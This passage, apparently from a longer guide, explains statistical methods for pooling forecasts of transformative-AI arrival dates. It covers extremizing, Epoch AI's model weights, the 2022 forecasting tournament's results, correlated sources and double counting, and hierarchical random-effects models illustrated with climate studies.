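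Real forecasters are often overconfident, and in that case the extra width helps. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work by Stephen Hora showing that a linear pool of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than any of them. AI forecasters seem to be overconfident too. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Performance on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, landed in the far right tail of what the forecasters had predicted. A wide pool would have done better, but it could not have corrected their shared tendency to guess too low.

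With enough past data, a forecaster can correct the width of a pooled forecast directly. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) pools two forecasts of the date of the first hard freeze at 103 places in Norway and nearby. Two of its pooling rules have parameters that stretch or shrink the pooled curve, and these are estimated from earlier freezes. The problem closely resembles forecasting an AI timeline, including the difficulty that simulations can end before the event happens. But AI forecasters can't estimate these parameters from past events, because transformative AI arrives at most once, while a hard freeze comes nearly every year.

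### Extremizing

*Extremizing* corrects for underconfidence by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1. In the example with two clues, d = 2 turns odds of 4 to 1 (80%) into the correct odds of 16 to 1. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, 4 to 1 would already have been correct, and extremizing would have made the forecast worse.

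In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues tested the method on about 1,300 forecasters who had answered 69 geopolitical questions. They scored each pooling rule by its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The extremized geometric mean of odds did best. The plain geometric mean did worse than some more complicated rules but better than both the average and the median probability. The forecasters had plenty of separate knowledge, since few people follow the same countries and the same news. But the researchers could also choose the best power after seeing the answers. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) warns that a power chosen in hindsight may not work on new questions.

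Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden found a way to choose the power in advance. They treated pooling as a game in which a forecaster picks a rule, and an opponent then decides who knows what to make that rule perform as badly as possible. The opponent is limited by one condition, roughly that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the one before. The power that does best in the worst case approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows.

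They proved this for estimates of quantities, and Sevilla tried it on probabilities using 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The scores below are logarithmic, so confident errors are penalized heavily, and lower scores are better. All the pools give more weight to recent predictions.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.370 |
| Same, with Neyman and Roughgarden's power | 0.351 |
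| Same, with the best fixed power in hindsight (1.55) | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's power, with a 36% baseline | 0.340 |

In the last row, their method pushes the pool away from a *baseline* instead of from 50%, which matters a great deal for timelines. (Sevilla's baseline was the share of questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance.) Suppose two forecasters both started at 10%, saw independent evidence and moved to 20%. Squaring the pooled odds of 1 to 4 gives 1 to 16, or 6%, although both forecasters' evidence raised their estimates. Applying the same power relative to the 10% baseline gives 36%, which is also what you get by multiplying the baseline odds by both likelihood ratios.

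Neyman commented that forecasters who agree closely probably share much of their information, so their pool needs less extremizing. AI forecasters share much of their information, since most follow the same METR reports and benchmarks. How much to extremize depends on the effective number of sources, meaning the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the actual ones. If that number is close to one, the best power is 1, which means no extremizing.

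### Epoch AI's 2023 exercise

Epoch AI's review of the timelines of the early 2020s shows how one group made these choices. Eight staff members gave weights to five models and, separately, to five judgment-based forecasts. A model's weight was meant to reflect how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, while a judgment-based forecast was weighted by how likely the person or group behind it was to be well calibrated on this subject. The review came with a warning that its averages did not necessarily reflect what the staff believed overall.

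| Forecast | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% |
| Pace of past AI insights | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% |
| Brain emulation | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% |
| **Judgments** | | | |
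| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 60% |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 40% |

Samotsvety's eight forecasters got five times as much weight as the 738 researchers in the survey. (The individual weights actually average 0.52 for biological anchors and 0.14 for economic growth, but this changes the result by only about one percentage point.)

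Epoch AI used a linear pool for the models because it treated them as competing approaches that start from different assumptions. For the judgments, it used the geometric mean of odds, reasoning that each forecaster had already taken everything into account and that the aim was to combine their information.

That division is sensible, but the model weights leave out the chance that every model is wrong. Staff rated each model's chance of being right, and Epoch AI then scaled the weights to add up to 1. Someone who gives each of five models a 4% chance of being essentially accurate ends up with the same weights as someone who gives each a 20% chance, even though the first person thinks there is an 80% chance that none of the models is right. A better pool would include "none of these" as a sixth entry with its own broad distribution, much as Cotra reserved 10% for requirements above all her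 anchors.

The rounded table is enough to test how much each choice mattered:

| Chance by 2050 | Models | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights, linear pool | 29% | 57% |
| Average weights, geometric mean of odds | 24% | 57% |
| Equal weights, linear pool | 20% | 53% |
| Lowest and highest staff member, linear pool | 16% and 41% | 54% and 59% |
| Published | 27% | 57% |

The choice of pooling formula makes no visible difference for the judgments, because the forecasts are close together and none is extreme. For the models, it changes the result by five percentage points. The weights matter more for the chance by 2050, although Epoch AI thought the formula mattered even more than the weights. Replacing the weights of the staff member who most distrusted biological anchors with those of the one who most trusted them changes the result by 25 percentage points.

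The published 27% comes from curves that Epoch AI fitted to each forecast, and those curves don't pass exactly through the figures in the table. The discrepancy is clearest at 2030, where the five models gave 8%, 6%, 4%, 1% and 3%, but the published average is 8%. Half the weight was on models that gave 6% or less, so the average should have been about 6%. The fitting therefore changed the 2030 figure by more than the choice between the two pooling formulas would have.

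Extremizing the judgments would have changed them more. With a power of 1.73 and no baseline, their chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 24% to 12%, while the chance by 2100 rises from 88% to 97%. This much narrower timeline would be justified only if Samotsvety, Metaculus, Cotra and the others had largely separate evidence, but Cotra's forecast came from her own published model, which the others could read.

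### Equal weights, trust and test questions

Economists have often found equal weights hard to beat. Krüger shows that they are optimal for a linear pool under the same family of scoring rules if all the sources are equally accurate on average and every pair disagrees by the same amount on average. Equal accuracy is a reasonable starting assumption when nobody has a track record, but the assumption of equal disagreement is often false for timelines. For example, three of Epoch AI's five models extrapolate from broad historical patterns and give 8% to 11% by 2050. Equal weights give that approach three fifths of the total because more people published versions of it.

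Weights based on trust can correct for this, and they can reflect information that no formula has, such as the discovery that a model's main input was wrong. But people tend to trust forecasts they already agree with. Epoch AI noticed that staff who favoured biological anchors also tended to favour Cotra's personal forecast. Judging a method before seeing its answer would help, but people already know the answers that famous forecasts gave. Showing the result under several people's weights, as in the table above, at least makes the effect visible.

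Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead bases experts' weights on how well they answer test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers, but the experts don't. For each question, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are to get the expert's weight, but gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst then uses these weights in a linear pool.

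The calibration score penalizes overconfidence severely. With 20 test questions, about two answers should fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. Suppose the misses are split evenly between high and low, and the other answers evenly around the median. The score is then about 0.62 for four misses, 0.10 for six and 0.0001 for ten. An expert who misses half the time therefore has almost no influence, however narrow their ranges.

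Choosing the test is difficult for AI timelines because transformative AI has not yet arrived, so the questions have to be about something else, such as next year's benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues note that weighting forecasters by their track records has substantially improved accuracy on short-range questions, but they call extending this to distant questions an open problem. They suggest tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn which kinds of forecaster predict AI best. A hierarchical model doesn't need a test because it estimates the spread between sources from the forecasts themselves, but it can't detect an error that all the sources share.

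### What the 2022 tournament found

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose forecasts Hadshar used as inputs to a timeline model. Its superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

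Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

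Bayesian reweighting would clearly favour the experts here, but how much depends on how independent the four outcomes are. If they were fully independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1. Starting from equal weights, the experts would end up with 98% of the weight in the first case and 72% in the second. On the tournament's question about transformative AI by 2070, the median expert gave 16% and the median superforecaster 3.75%. Reweighting would raise the pooled chance from 10% to 16% in the first case and to 12.5% in the second.

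If the weights are set from the AI questions alone, even the smaller adjustment may reward optimism about technology instead of skill. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on questions about green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than the superforecasters did. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and their forecasts happened to be closer to the truth for AI and further from it for green technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

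Pooling forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual forecaster. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

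The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whether accurate short-range forecasters held distinctive views about the distant future, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore have changed the pooled risk estimates little, and the track records gave little help in choosing between people who disagreed about the long run. Accurate forecasters may still be better at distant questions, but nobody can score those answers yet. The risk of a catastrophe is also a different question from the date of a milestone.

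More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' should rise ninefold, and if he hasn't, it should fall by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09.

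## Finding and correcting double counting

Suppose two forecasters used to give a milestone a 20% chance by 2030, and both now give it 50%. The combined forecast should be 50% if the same evidence changed both their minds, and 80% if each had independent evidence.

Two forecasters each start at odds of 1:4 and move to 1:1, so the evidence behind each forecast has a likelihood ratio of 4. If they saw the same evidence, it counts once and the combined odds stay at 1:1. If their evidence was independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, and the combined odds are 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 4:1.

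Most pairs of forecasters share some evidence and have some of their own. To combine their forecasts, work out what someone who had seen only the shared evidence would believe. Then

combined odds = first odds × second odds ÷ odds from the shared evidence alone

This is the rule for two analysts with a common prior, except that the shared evidence now counts as part of the prior. (The private evidence still has to be independent.) For two forecasts of 50% that started at 20%:

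| Chance given only the shared evidence | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 20% (nothing shared except the starting point) | 80% |
| 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% |

The last row is surprising because the combined forecast is only 30%, even though both forecasters had raised their estimates overall. The shared evidence had raised the chance to 70%, and each forecaster then learned something that lowered it to 50%. Because those two pieces of evidence were independent, together they lower it to 30%. Robert Clemen also found some effects of overlap surprising in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987). The published forecasts are identical in all four rows, so nobody can combine them correctly without finding out what evidence they are based on.

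### What sources can share

Shared *data* is the simplest case. If two people both raised their forecasts after reading the same METR report, the report should count once.

Sources can also share a *model assumption* while using different data. Cotra and Hadshar both used progress in image classification to estimate algorithmic progress in general, and both got growth rates that were much too low. More data would not have helped, because the mistake was in how they used the data. A forecaster can test for this by changing the assumption in every model at once and seeing how far the combined forecast moves.

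*Deference* is harder to spot. Suppose Ana's evidence leads her to give a milestone a 50% chance. Ben's own evidence points to 20%, but he respects Ana and settles on 35%, halfway between. An equal average of their forecasts is 42.5%, which gives Ana's evidence three quarters of the weight. Comparing their reading lists would not reveal the problem, because Ben may never have seen Ana's data, but asking him what he thought before he heard from Ana would.

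Finally, forecasters can share a *prior*. Five people who start at 10% and learn nothing will still say 10%. Multiplying their odds of 1:9 gives 1:59,049, as if each had discovered strong evidence against the milestone. Correcting this for n forecasters means dividing the product by the prior odds n − 1 times, which here restores the 10%. If the 10% was a bad starting point, all five forecasts share the error, and comparing them can't reveal it.

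### How many independent sources there really are

Forecasters often know that their sources overlap but can't list what the sources share. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) models this overlap by treating each source's estimate as the truth plus a normally distributed error, and allowing the errors to be correlated. Winkler found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the strength of the correlation. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows how to convert the correlation into an effective number of sources.

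Suppose n sources estimate the year of a milestone, each with error variance s². Let r be the correlation between any two errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each error then behaves like the sum of a part common to all the sources, with variance rs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging the estimates shrinks the individual parts but does nothing to the common one:

variance of the average = rs² + (1 − r)s²/n = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

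The average of m independent sources has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Sources | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

As the number of sources n grows, the equivalent number of independent sources m approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between the sources' errors. At r = 0.5, no number of sources is worth more than two independent ones. If each source is typically wrong by 10 years, the average of ten independent sources is typically wrong by 3.2 years. With r = 0.5, the average of ten sources is typically wrong by 7.4 years, and the average of a thousand by 7.1.

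When sources are correlated, one independent source can add more than many further sources of the same kind. A forecaster with ten sources correlated at r = 0.5 has the equivalent of 1.8 independent ones. Finding 90 more of the same kind adds less than 0.2 to that total, while a single independent source of the same accuracy adds 1.

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models each expert's forecast as a weighted average of the same cues plus some random error. If two experts each rely on a single, different cue and make no random error, their forecasts are exactly as correlated as the cues. For example, if one person watches coding benchmarks and another watches mathematics benchmarks, and both sets of scores jump with every new model, their forecasts will move together even if they never talk. Random error lowers the correlation, so a low correlation doesn't always mean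 that experts have separate knowledge.

They also cite measured correlations. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Putting 0.60 into the formula makes the thirteen worth 1.6 independent forecasters. That is probably too low, because r in the formula is the correlation between forecasters' errors, and people who forecast the same thing well will give similar answers even if their errors are unrelated.

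### When a source gets a negative weight

The formula for m assumes equally accurate sources. With unequal ones, the weights that minimise the error can do something odd. For two sources A and B, with error standard deviations a and b, the best weight for B is

weight of B = (a² − rab)/(a² + b² − 2rab)

This is negative whenever r is greater than a/b. Suppose A says 2035 and is typically wrong by 5 years, while B says 2041 and is typically wrong by 10:

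| Error correlation | Weight of B | Combined date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2036 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2035 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 2033 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 2032 |

At the higher correlations, the combined date is earlier than either forecast. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains why. A and B tend to miss in the same direction, and B tends to miss by more. If B is later than A, both are most likely too late, and the gap between them suggests by how much. B gets a weight of exactly zero if it is A's forecast plus random error, as when someone repeats a forecast from memory, because it then adds no information to A.

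The logic is sound, but it requires a good estimate of r. If r is 0.8, a weight of −0.33 reduces the typical error from 5 years to 4.5. If r is 0.5, the same weight raises it to 5.8. The weights are even less stable when the sources are similarly accurate. With r = 0.95, B's weight is −0.45 if the standard deviations are 9 years for A and 10 for B, and 1.45 if they are the other way round. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* (1992) gives this instability as an important reason why weights that allow for accuracy and dependence have tended to do poorly in practice.

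The usual fix for negative weights is to set them to zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that a different cutoff often works better, and in forecasts of the European economy it sometimes beat the zero cutoff by more than 10%. They chose the cutoff using a long series of past forecasts and outcomes. No such series exists for transformative AI, so a timeline forecaster who calculates a negative weight should probably drop the source.

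### What tests of expert panels have found

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, tested for dependence between experts on panels organised by Delft University of Technology. Besides the questions of interest, the experts had answered test questions. Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true answer to each test question, then compared the pattern with simulated panels of independent experts. On one panel, all eight experts were too low on 8 of the 23 test questions. If they had been independent, and each had been too low just as often, all eight would have been too low on less than one question on average.

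They rejected independence at the 5% level in 12 of the 26 panels with a result, and thought this might indicate weaker dependence than many people would have expected. (A misprint in their conclusion says they rejected *dependence*.) But they noticed that the rejections came mostly from panels with many test questions. They rejected independence in 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 questions and in only 1 of the 14 with fewer. This suggests that dependence was common and the short tests couldn't detect it.

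Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied this again in 40 larger panels. He measured where each true answer fell in each expert's distribution and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If we use that as r, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent experts. The experts were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the truth, so their medians shared more error than their ranges did.

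Cooke also checked whether agreement is a sign of accuracy, and on its own it wasn't. Experts whose ranges hit and missed along with everyone else's tended to be the better ones on panels that were accurate overall, and the worse ones on panels that weren't. Cooke himself says this is hardly surprising, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use consensus as evidence before knowing whether the group is accurate.

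A formal correction for correlation can also go wrong. Kallen and Cooke tried combining experts with a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into one and allows for correlation between them. On the panel of eight, where the average correlation was 0.55, the copula scored only 0.0001 for calibration, compared with 0.15 for a plain equal-weight pool. On a panel of property investors, the scores were 0.02 and 0.12. The copula method multiplies the experts' densities, so one expert's near-zero probability makes the combined probability near zero, as in the logarithmic pool, and the combined range is far too narrow. The method also used the same correlation for every pair of experts.

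### Why people miss the overlap

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people notice double counting when they have all the information they need to do so. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75.

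One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw the first computer's 12, and then the average of that 12 with each of the other three numbers, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the original numbers, for example by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 to get 9. The instructions explained the set-up in detail, and participants had to pass a quiz on it before starting. Averaging the second group's four numbers as shown gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

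The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of ten rounds. On a scale where 0 is the correct calculation and 1 is taking every message at face value, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 for people who saw the overlapping messages and 0.05 for those who saw the separate numbers. Most people were close to one end of the scale or the other. Tripling the payment made people work longer but barely changed the median for overlapping messages (0.65).

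Two changes did help. The median fell to 0 when there were only two computers and one average. And when participants saw both kinds of message during the experiment, which drew their attention to the difference, the vast majority answered correctly. They could already do the arithmetic but hadn't realised that the problem required it.

People who double counted overreacted to the first computer's number, guessing too high when it was high and too low when it was low, so their errors had no consistent direction. A forecaster making the same mistake about AI would shift their timeline too far whenever a widely read report came out, because they would count the report again each time it was reflected in a survey, a crowd forecast or a blog post. Timeline forecasters also have a harder task than the students, because nobody gives them a diagram showing who copied whom.

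### Mapping the sources

They can draw one themselves. The first step is to list the sources and write down what each depends on, including other sources on the list. For the forecasts in Epoch AI's review and a later model, it might look like this:

| Source | What feeds it |
|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Trends in hardware, spending and algorithms; brain estimates; Cotra's judgment |
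| Davidson's later model | Biological anchors; assumptions about AI speeding up research |
| Cotra's personal forecast | Biological anchors with updated inputs |
| Karnofsky's forecast | Biological anchors; conversations with Cotra |
| Metaculus and Samotsvety | Biological anchors and other models; new AI systems |
| Surveys of researchers | New AI systems; benchmark results |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | The history of AI research; comparisons with other technologies |

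In a comment on Epoch AI's review, a reader pointed out some of these links: Cotra and Karnofsky influenced each other heavily, and Metaculus and Samotsvety already took the biological anchors model into account. The reader saw a severe echo chamber in most of the forecasts and therefore gave much more weight to the semi-informative priors.

Giving an independent forecast extra weight is reasonable up to a point. Suppose four forecasts have r = 0.8, which makes them worth 1.2 independent sources, and a fifth is independent and equally accurate. The fifth should then get 46% of the weight, compared with 20% in an equal average. But if its typical error is twice as large as the others', its share falls to 18%. The semi-informative priors use no information about how capable AI has become, which is a good reason to expect larger errors from them.

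The second step is to merge sources that get most of their content from the same parent source. Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts are good candidates. Cotra gave transformative AI a 60% chance by 2050 and Karnofsky gave it 44%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 52%. Pooling this merged forecast in the same way with Samotsvety (60%), Metaculus (63%) and the 2022 survey (40%) gives 54%, almost the same as pooling all five separately. Merging makes little difference here because the forecasts were already close together.

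The third step, discounting the overlap that remains, matters far more. Suppose everyone started from the 11% that the semi-informative priors give for 2050. In odds, the pooled 54% is 9.4 times as high as that starting point. Four independent sources would justify multiplying the starting odds by 9.4 four times. With correlated errors, the effective number m replaces the four:

combined odds = starting odds × 9.4^m

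(This is exact for normally distributed measurements and rough for anything else.) The last step is to run the calculation with high and low values of r:

| Error correlation | Effective number | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 88% |
| 0 | 4 | 99.9% |

Treating five forecasts between 40% and 63% as independent would imply that the milestone is 99.9% certain, which nobody should conclude from them. The choice between 0.4 and 0.8 changes the answer by 25 percentage points. Using a starting probability of 30% instead of 11% would lower the 88% to 73%.

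The exponent m is the power used in extremizing, applied relative to a baseline. Neyman and Roughgarden's power of 1.73 for a large crowd corresponds to an r of about 0.58. AI forecasters have so much in common that their r is probably higher, so the combined forecast should stay fairly close to the ordinary pool.

Without past errors to measure, a forecaster has to estimate r by judgment. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that correlations people stated directly varied less than correlations derived from their answers to other kinds of question. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* adds that averaging several people's answers usually improves accuracy much more than questioning one person in several ways. A forecaster could ask a few colleagues for r and use their lowest and highest answers in the last step.

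### Whether agreement between methods strengthens the signal

Sarma and colleagues' descriptions of surveys, prediction markets and computation-based models suggest that the three methods are not independent, although they argue that the shift to earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in three independent methods. They say that prediction markets often move quickly after a major model release. The median on Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They also say that events such as the release of GPT-3 can change survey answers. Analysts moved the dates from computation-based models earlier by including the faster growth in computing and algorithms that produced those same releases.

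Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035, and thinks that a shift to earlier dates in any one of the methods has a likelihood ratio of 2. One shift raises the chance to 33%. Three independent shifts would raise it to 67%. With r = 0.4 the three raise it to 44%, and with r = 0.8 only to 36%, so the second and third methods add little to the first. A forecaster who took the new models into account before looking at any of the methods should move even less.

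The claim is right in direction but much too strong. The agreement rules out some mundane explanations. A change in a survey's wording could move the survey's median, and a change in who uses Metaculus could move the Metaculus median, but neither would move all three methods. However, the methods could still agree because everyone is reading too much into the same benchmark results. Agreement between several methods from a single team, such as the AI Futures Project's, deserves even less weight. Statistics on employment and productivity would be a better check, because they depend on whether AI is useful at work and not on how forecasters interpret its test scores.

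### Giving less weight to near-duplicates

Climate researchers have a similar problem with collections of models. Averaging the scenarios in a database gives the most weight to whichever team submitted the most. In its report on 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC left 13 scenarios from one modelling group out of its statistics on global emissions because their emissions were virtually identical. It kept them for other questions, where they still added information.

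Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, propose replacing such one-off decisions with explicit weights. They weight each scenario by its relevance to the question, its quality, and how much information it adds to the rest (its diversity). Applying these weights to the IPCC's latest database reduced the dominance of the most heavily represented models and studies, and changed the dates for reaching net-zero emissions. Climate modellers already give less weight to models that resemble others, and some also weight models by how well they reproduce past observations.

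A simple version of the idea scores the similarity of each pair of sources from 0 to 1, then divides each source's weight by 1 plus its total similarity to the others. Three identical sources would each keep a third of their weight. In Epoch AI's review, the three historical models give transformative AI an 11%, 8% and 8% chance by 2050, and biological anchors gives it 47%. The equally weighted average of the four is 18%. If the three historical models have a similarity of 0.5 to one another and none to biological anchors, each keeps half its weight and the average rises to 24%. If they are treated as identical, the average rises to 28%.

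The scores should depend on how the sources were built, not on how closely their answers agree. Two good models can give similar answers because both are right, and reducing their weight for agreeing would penalize accuracy. The three historical models should get less weight because they all extrapolate from the long-run past, and that reason would apply equally if their answers were decades apart.

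## Building a hierarchical model

Similarity scores and error correlations mostly come from a forecaster's judgment. A *hierarchical model* estimates part of this information from the forecasts themselves. It assigns each source its own error, then uses the scatter of the answers to estimate how much the sources differ beyond those errors. Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 climate assessment, recommend this kind of model for combining published studies. Researchers in medicine, psychology and ecology already use the method, which they call random-effects meta-analysis.

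### The model in two lines

ŷⱼ ~ N(yⱼ, σⱼ)

yⱼ ~ N(Y, τ)

N(a, b) is a normal curve with mean a and standard deviation b, and the symbol ~ means "is drawn from". In the first line, study j reported the answer ŷⱼ with an error of σⱼ, and yⱼ is the answer it would have reached with unlimited data. In the second line, the answers yⱼ vary around an overall mean Y with a standard deviation of τ (tau).

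Setting τ to zero amounts to assuming that every study would reach the same answer if it had enough data. Statisticians call this the *fixed-effects* version. The choice also changes how much each study counts, because

weight of study j ∝ 1/(σⱼ² + τ²)

When τ is zero, a study with an error of 0.1 gets 25 times the weight of one with an error of 0.5. When τ is 0.9, it gets only 1.3 times the weight, because precision adds little when a study measures the wrong thing.

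### How cold the ice age was

Marvel and Webb try the model on a disputed quantity, how much colder the Earth was about 21,000 years ago. They list 33 estimates from reconstructions and climate models, which range from 2.7 to 7.2°C of cooling. With τ set to zero, the 90% range is 4.5 to 4.8°C. When they let the studies differ and put very broad priors on both Y and τ, it becomes 4.8 to 5.9°C. The second range is almost four times as wide, and the two meet only at 4.8°C.

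Only ten of the listed estimates come with a stated error, but a rough calculation with those ten comes close to both ranges and shows why they differ. One study reported both the least cooling of the ten, 3.6°C, and the smallest error, 0.12°C. Raising τ from zero to 1°C reduces that study's share of the total weight from 48% to about 13% and moves the overall mean from 4.7 to 5.4°C. The fixed-effects estimate was therefore too warm as well as too narrow, unless that team really did measure the ice age several times more accurately than most of the others.

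They also tried using a single 2020 study, which found 6.1°C with a small error, as the prior for the overall mean. If studies can differ, the range becomes 6.2 to 5.6°C. If they can't, the other studies outweigh the prior and the range hardly changes. The 2020 study is also in the list of estimates, so unless they removed it first, they counted it twice.

### Twin peaks

The studies so far all estimated one quantity in different ways. Combining evidence is harder when two lines of evidence bear on a quantity through different theories, which Marvel and Webb call the "Twin Peaks" problem. They estimate the *feedback parameter*, the extra energy the Earth sends into space for each degree of warming, which determines climate sensitivity. Modern warming points to a value of about 1.0 watts per square metre, while the ice age evidence in the 2020 assessment points to about 1.7.

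If the two lines of evidence are independent, the standard rule is to multiply their likelihoods. The product is large only where the two curves overlap, so two lines that disagree can produce a narrower combined range than two that roughly agree. With normal curves, the combined range stays the same width however far apart they are, so disagreement still adds no uncertainty. Multiplying the earlier forecasts of 2030 and 2060 gave 2045, give or take 3.5 years, and equally wide forecasts of 2044 and 2046 would have given the same result.

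In the climate case the conflict was mild. John Eyre, commenting on the draft, pointed out that the two curves overlapped quite a lot, and Marvel and Webb agreed, removing a sentence that suggested otherwise. But their question of whether the two lines of evidence are measuring the same thing is also the right one to ask about AI timelines.

They answer it by comparing two models. In the simple one, the feedback parameter was the same in the ice age as it is today. In the other, it changes with temperature, by an amount that the model treats as unknown. Then

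posterior odds of the models = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* is a likelihood ratio for whole models. It compares the probability of all the evidence under each model, averaged over that model's unknown quantities. The factor is 1.33 in favour of the more complicated model with the 2020 assessment's evidence, but 0.93, slightly against it, with the colder 2020 reconstruction.

Neither figure is strong evidence for either model. Someone who started at even odds would then give the complicated model 57% in the first case and 48% in the second. Someone who was 90% sure of the simple model would still be 87% sure after the first. Marvel and Webb suggest averaging the two models' answers, weighted by these probabilities, and they accept that the prior odds will largely determine the result. When Eyre objected to subjective odds, Marvel and Webb replied that grounding them in evidence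 would mean debating that evidence, then the evidence behind it, and so on, and that an analysis has to stop somewhere.

The random-effects model allows for a difference between the forecasts of 2030 and 2060. It also centres on 2045, but the standard deviation of that centre rises to about 15 years, because the gap between the forecasts now counts as evidence that τ is large. This width is much more sensible, though the single peak at 2045 is still a problem if the two forecasts are rival accounts and one of them is right.

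### Letting experts supply the priors

Marvel and Webb propose that the organisers of an assessment choose the model and the priors on Y and τ. Each expert would then state priors on the model's other unknown quantities. The organisers would average these priors with equal weights, then reweight the experts by how well their priors predicted the evidence, as Davidson did with his rival rules.

If one of two experts gave a 1% chance to what researchers then observed, and the other gave it 20%, the first would end up with 5% of the weight. In their replies to reviewers, Marvel and Webb explain that weighting experts this way lets an assessment include stubborn experts without anyone having to decide whom to exclude for stubbornness.

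The scheme only works if the experts' priors imply probabilities for something observable. We can't score an expert who just says "2040", but we can score one who says that the time horizon of AI systems will double every six months, because METR's next measurements will be much more probable under some doubling times than others.

### Five invented sources

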